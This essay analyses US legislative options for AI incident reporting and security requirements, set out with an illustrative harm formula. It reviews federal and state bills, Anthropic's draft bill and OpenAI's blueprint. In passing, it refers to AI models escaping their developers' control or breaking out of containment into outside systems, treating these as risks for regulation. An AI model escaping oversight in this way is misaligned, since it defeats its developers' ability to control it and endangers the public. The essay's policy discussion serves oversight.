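Congress could also make lawsuits easier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

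### A small model of the choice

Lawsuits and reports both come after an incident, but a report can also reduce the loss while there is still something to save. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

yearly harm = *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* × (1 − *d* × *a*)

Here *p* is the chance of an incident in a year, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *s* is the share of incidents that the required security measures prevent. *d* is the chance that the developer detects and reports an incident, and *a* is the share of the loss that a report averts.

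The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. The two cases are a stolen model and a flaw in software that several developers use. In both, the chance of an incident is 10% a year and the loss is $1 billion, so the average harm with neither rule is $100 million a year. A report does little to reduce the harm from a stolen model, because nobody can retrieve it. It helps much more with the shared flaw, because the other developers can fix it.

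| | *s* | *d* | *a* | Security alone | Reporting alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $50 million | $97.5 million | $48.75 million |
| Shared flaw | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $50 million | $60 million | $30 million |

For the shared flaw with both rules, the sum is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 billion × (1 − 0.4), or $30 million.

Reporting alone does better than security alone whenever *d* × *a* is greater than *s*. For the shared flaw, *d* × *a* is 0.4, so reporting would do better if the required security stopped fewer than 40% of incidents. That is quite possible when a failure is new and officials don't know what to require. If their rule stopped only a fifth of incidents, yearly harm would be $80 million with security alone and $60 million with reporting alone. For the stolen model, reporting would do better only if security stopped fewer than 2.5% of thefts.

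Each rule saves less when the other is already in place. Reporting alone saves $40 million a year on the shared flaw, but $20 million once security requirements have halved the number of incidents.

The formula leaves out learning by other companies, which could change the result for theft. Suppose four other developers face the same risk, and security rules have already cut each one's expected loss to $50 million a year. If a report from the first victim lets them stop 70% of thefts instead of 50%, each expects to lose $30 million, and together they save $80 million a year. The report saves the victim only $1.25 million. Most of the value of reporting a theft may therefore come from what other developers learn, if officials pass on the cause.

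The estimate also leaves out deterrence. If the prospect of having to report a theft made developers careful enough to prevent 6% of thefts, that would save $6 million a year, more than twice what the report itself saves. The 6% comes from the fall in identity theft after data breach laws, and AI developers might respond quite differently.

Cost also matters. A security programme that cost $60 million a year would not be worth it in either case, since it prevents only $50 million of harm. A reporting duty that cost $1 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, even for theft. But if a stolen model could cause $10 billion of harm, the same security programme would prevent $500 million of harm. The case for expensive security depends heavily on how bad the worst incidents could be, which nobody knows.

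The formula also assumes that the thefts that get past security are as easy to detect as the others. They are probably harder to detect, because good security stops amateurs but not the most skilled thieves. If developers detected only 20% of these thefts, reporting would add only $0.5 million to what security saves.

### How each rule changes the other

Security rules help reporting mainly by requiring logs and monitoring. If poor logs lowered the chance of detecting the shared flaw from 80% to 30%, reporting alone would leave $85 million of yearly harm instead of $60 million. A legislature that can pass only a reporting rule should therefore include a logging requirement.

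Reports help officials write better security rules, and they can be useful before any break-in happens. Under Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, developers would regularly have testers attack their defences, then tell a government agency what categories of weakness the testers found and how far the repairs had got. They could also warn the agency and each other about distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. If every developer reported that the same kind of password system kept failing, the agency could prohibit it.

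This only works if the agency can write rules. Otherwise, it could collect evidence of the same weakness for years and do little more than publish advice.

The two rules can also conflict. Suppose a report costs a developer $1 million in paperwork and embarrassment, and a developer caught hiding an incident bears that cost plus a $1 million fine. By the reasoning in Laube and Böhme's model, the developer saves money by reporting if it expects at least a 50% chance of getting caught. Now add a security rule with a $10 million fine, and suppose the incident reveals that the developer broke it. Reporting now costs $11 million, so it saves money only if the chance of getting caught is at least 92%. Raising the fine for hiding an incident to $30 million would lower that threshold to 27%.

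Governments can also protect companies that report, but too much protection makes a security rule pointless. A developer could leave a known weakness in place and escape the fine by filing a report after each break-in. American aviation regulators compromise by usually not disciplining people who promptly report their own near misses. A similar compromise for AI would waive fines only for weaknesses that developers fix promptly.

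Whether a law should protect developers from victims' lawsuits is a separate question. Anthropic proposed that following a federal law should not by itself give a company immunity under state law. The result from Kolstad and colleagues supports this, because a law that shields developers from lawsuits needs a higher security standard to produce the same amount of care.

### Reporting first

Few people want only reporting rules. The main arguments for passing them first are that they are cheap, they give officials information, and legislators can agree on them without fixing a technical standard too early. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, made a version of the last argument in September. He said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both the large developers and safety advocates, so Congress could move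 quickly on them (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The history of state bills mostly supports this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS notes that legislators later removed compulsory outside evaluations from SB 53 and New York's law before passing them. It concludes that the strictest approaches have failed while more moderate ones have become law.

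But moderate bills can fail too, as Utah's HB 286 did. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The bill also covered child safety and gave whistleblowers a right to sue, so the reporting duty may not have caused its failure. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

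A reporting law can also take a long time to start working. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but in June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report under it. If Congress passed an AI reporting law and waited for reports before writing security rules, it might wait years, particularly since serious incidents are rare.

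The states' experience also suggests that reporting rules pass easily when they require little. California's trigger became narrower as the bill moved through the legislature, and New York's law lost its coverage of stolen weights. Reports under those triggers will give officials very little of the information that is supposed to justify adopting reporting rules first.

The worry about fixing a standard too early is a good reason to delay detailed rules for test environments, but not requirements for hardware keys or short access lists.

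### Security first

The opposite argument is that some harm is permanent, so a report of it always comes too late. Neuberger and Rosen hold similar views. Neuberger thinks the government should require labs to do much more, and Rosen considers the labs' security far too weak for the attackers they face. The formula supports this argument for theft, where security alone saves 20 times as much as reporting alone.

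Some politicians would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has built on their proposal and added mandatory reporting of breaches. Reports would be useful even if development were paused, because officials would need to know whether companies were obeying.

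Many proposed requirements depend on work that nobody has done. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require a government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are no agreed ways to measure two of the blueprint's central risks, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. Under the blueprint, the evaluator also could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would depend on whether the evaluator had enough staff to keep up with every new model.

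Introducing security requirements before incident reporting rules makes sense for measures that officials can define and check now. For other measures, it risks producing requirements that can't be applied until someone works out what they mean.

Delaying reporting rules also makes it harder to tell whether security requirements are working. If a rule required developers to keep test machines offline but nobody had to report failures, officials might believe for years that the rule was working while models kept getting out in other ways.

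### Both, with a federal minimum

Several proposals combine the two rules in one federal law, and the main dispute is over what happens to state laws. Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued at a panel on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard and warned that conflicting state rules could drive some smaller services out of certain states.

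Fiefia, who was also on the panel, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This division is sensible because a stolen model is equally dangerous in all 50 states and the same few developers would have to obey every state's rules anyway.

In 2025, the chief economist of CCIA, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws with a national standard would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is mostly irrelevant here because it covers state AI laws of every kind, and a duty on five companies to guard their weights and report thefts would hardly slow the spread of AI among ordinary businesses.

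If federal law sets a minimum, someone must decide which state laws are more protective, a problem raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report, but usually only after someone is hurt. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days but would cover theft even when no one is hurt. If a court compared the laws as a whole, New York might lose its shorter deadline because its law covers a narrower set of incidents. If the court compared them one provision at a time, New York's deadline and the federal act's wider coverage could both survive, which would protect the public better but leave developers with more than one set of rules to follow.

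OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress copy the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override them immediately, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors might take years. In the meantime, neither set of rules would fully work. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until officials certify that its federal replacement is running.

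### Neither, with voluntary testing

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary cooperation. According to CSIS, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Supporters argue that this gives officials early information without slowing American companies or locking in rules that will soon be out of date. The agreements are useful because they combine access to the developers' models with the government's expertise on weapons and foreign threats.

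Officials can learn what a model can do by testing it, but testing doesn't protect the weights or require the developer to report a theft. Developers that took part could still have poor security. The voluntary approach also relies on a company's own incentives, which are weakest for harms too large for it to pay for. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that the risks will be addressed without "really robust interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face", as quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

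The administration has not relied entirely on cooperation either. In June, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That weakens the argument that having no rules leaves companies free to innovate, because a developer without a written standard can't know in advance what will trigger such an order or how to get it lifted.

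### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the framework it published in June. The draft contains both kinds of rule. Developers would have to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). They would also have to "maintain a robust security programme", a company spokesperson said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

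Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Under the bill, the government could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

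Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Bullock thought the draft had better rules on auditors' access to information, but that it gave officials almost no power to write rules and did not require the government to license evaluators. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes Bullock's comments along with those of several harsher critics.

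The lack of rulemaking power matters most for security, because without a regulator that can define "robust", each developer will decide for itself what the word means until a court disagrees. New York's law lets a state department write rules to implement it. If the federal bill displaced that power without replacing it, officials could be less able to act on the reports they received.

The draft is stronger on reporting in one respect. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says it would require a report when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified, although it apparently didn't under California's law. The June framework would also make developers report stolen weights before anyone was hurt.

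The framework's deadline, however, is 15 days from reasonable belief, compared with 72 hours in New York. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the draft was weaker than some state laws on reporting timelines, internal use and the types of risk it covered. He also noted that Anthropic's own framework had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. This is a fair criticism, since a draft that drops some of those measures doesn't meet Anthropic's condition.

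The advocate Nathan Calvin objected to a provision that appears to stop states from suspending a dangerous model themselves. Combined with the high threshold for federal action, it could leave the public less protected than under existing law. Cimino replied that Anthropic wants any override of state law to be narrow. The company planned to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. It was also reconsidering the risk thresholds, which it had taken from California's law, and looking at stricter duties to report incidents.

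There is a reasonable case for limiting the power to shut down models. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse that power, and the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and suspended its models. But Anthropic would gain commercially from a law that made its models harder to suspend. The risk of abuse doesn't justify weak rules on protecting weights or reporting thefts, because an official who can require better logs has much less scope for abuse than one who can switch off a company's main product.

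### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were an important factor in their choice. The new Congress meets in January. Any law will need Republican support, because ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of both houses.

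Incident reporting has some support in both parties. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, is one of three leaders of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out what happened. This is a weak substitute for a reporting rule because companies can decline to talk to the caucus, but it shows that members of both parties want the information.

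Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed prompt reporting of loss of control, failed safeguards and dangerous hacking abilities. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants mandatory incident reporting, along with liability rules and government power to halt the most dangerous models.

Security requirements also have prominent supporters, but these supporters disagree more about the method. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Senator Mark Warner would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representative Gottheimer would have the NSA review models before release. Each of these proposals would need new staff and technical methods, while a reporting rule mainly needs an agreed trigger and an office to read the reports.

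States may move faster than Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments in November. They could pass reporting rules that cover stolen model weights before a federal law exists, and under Trahan's revision those rules could stay in force after one passes.
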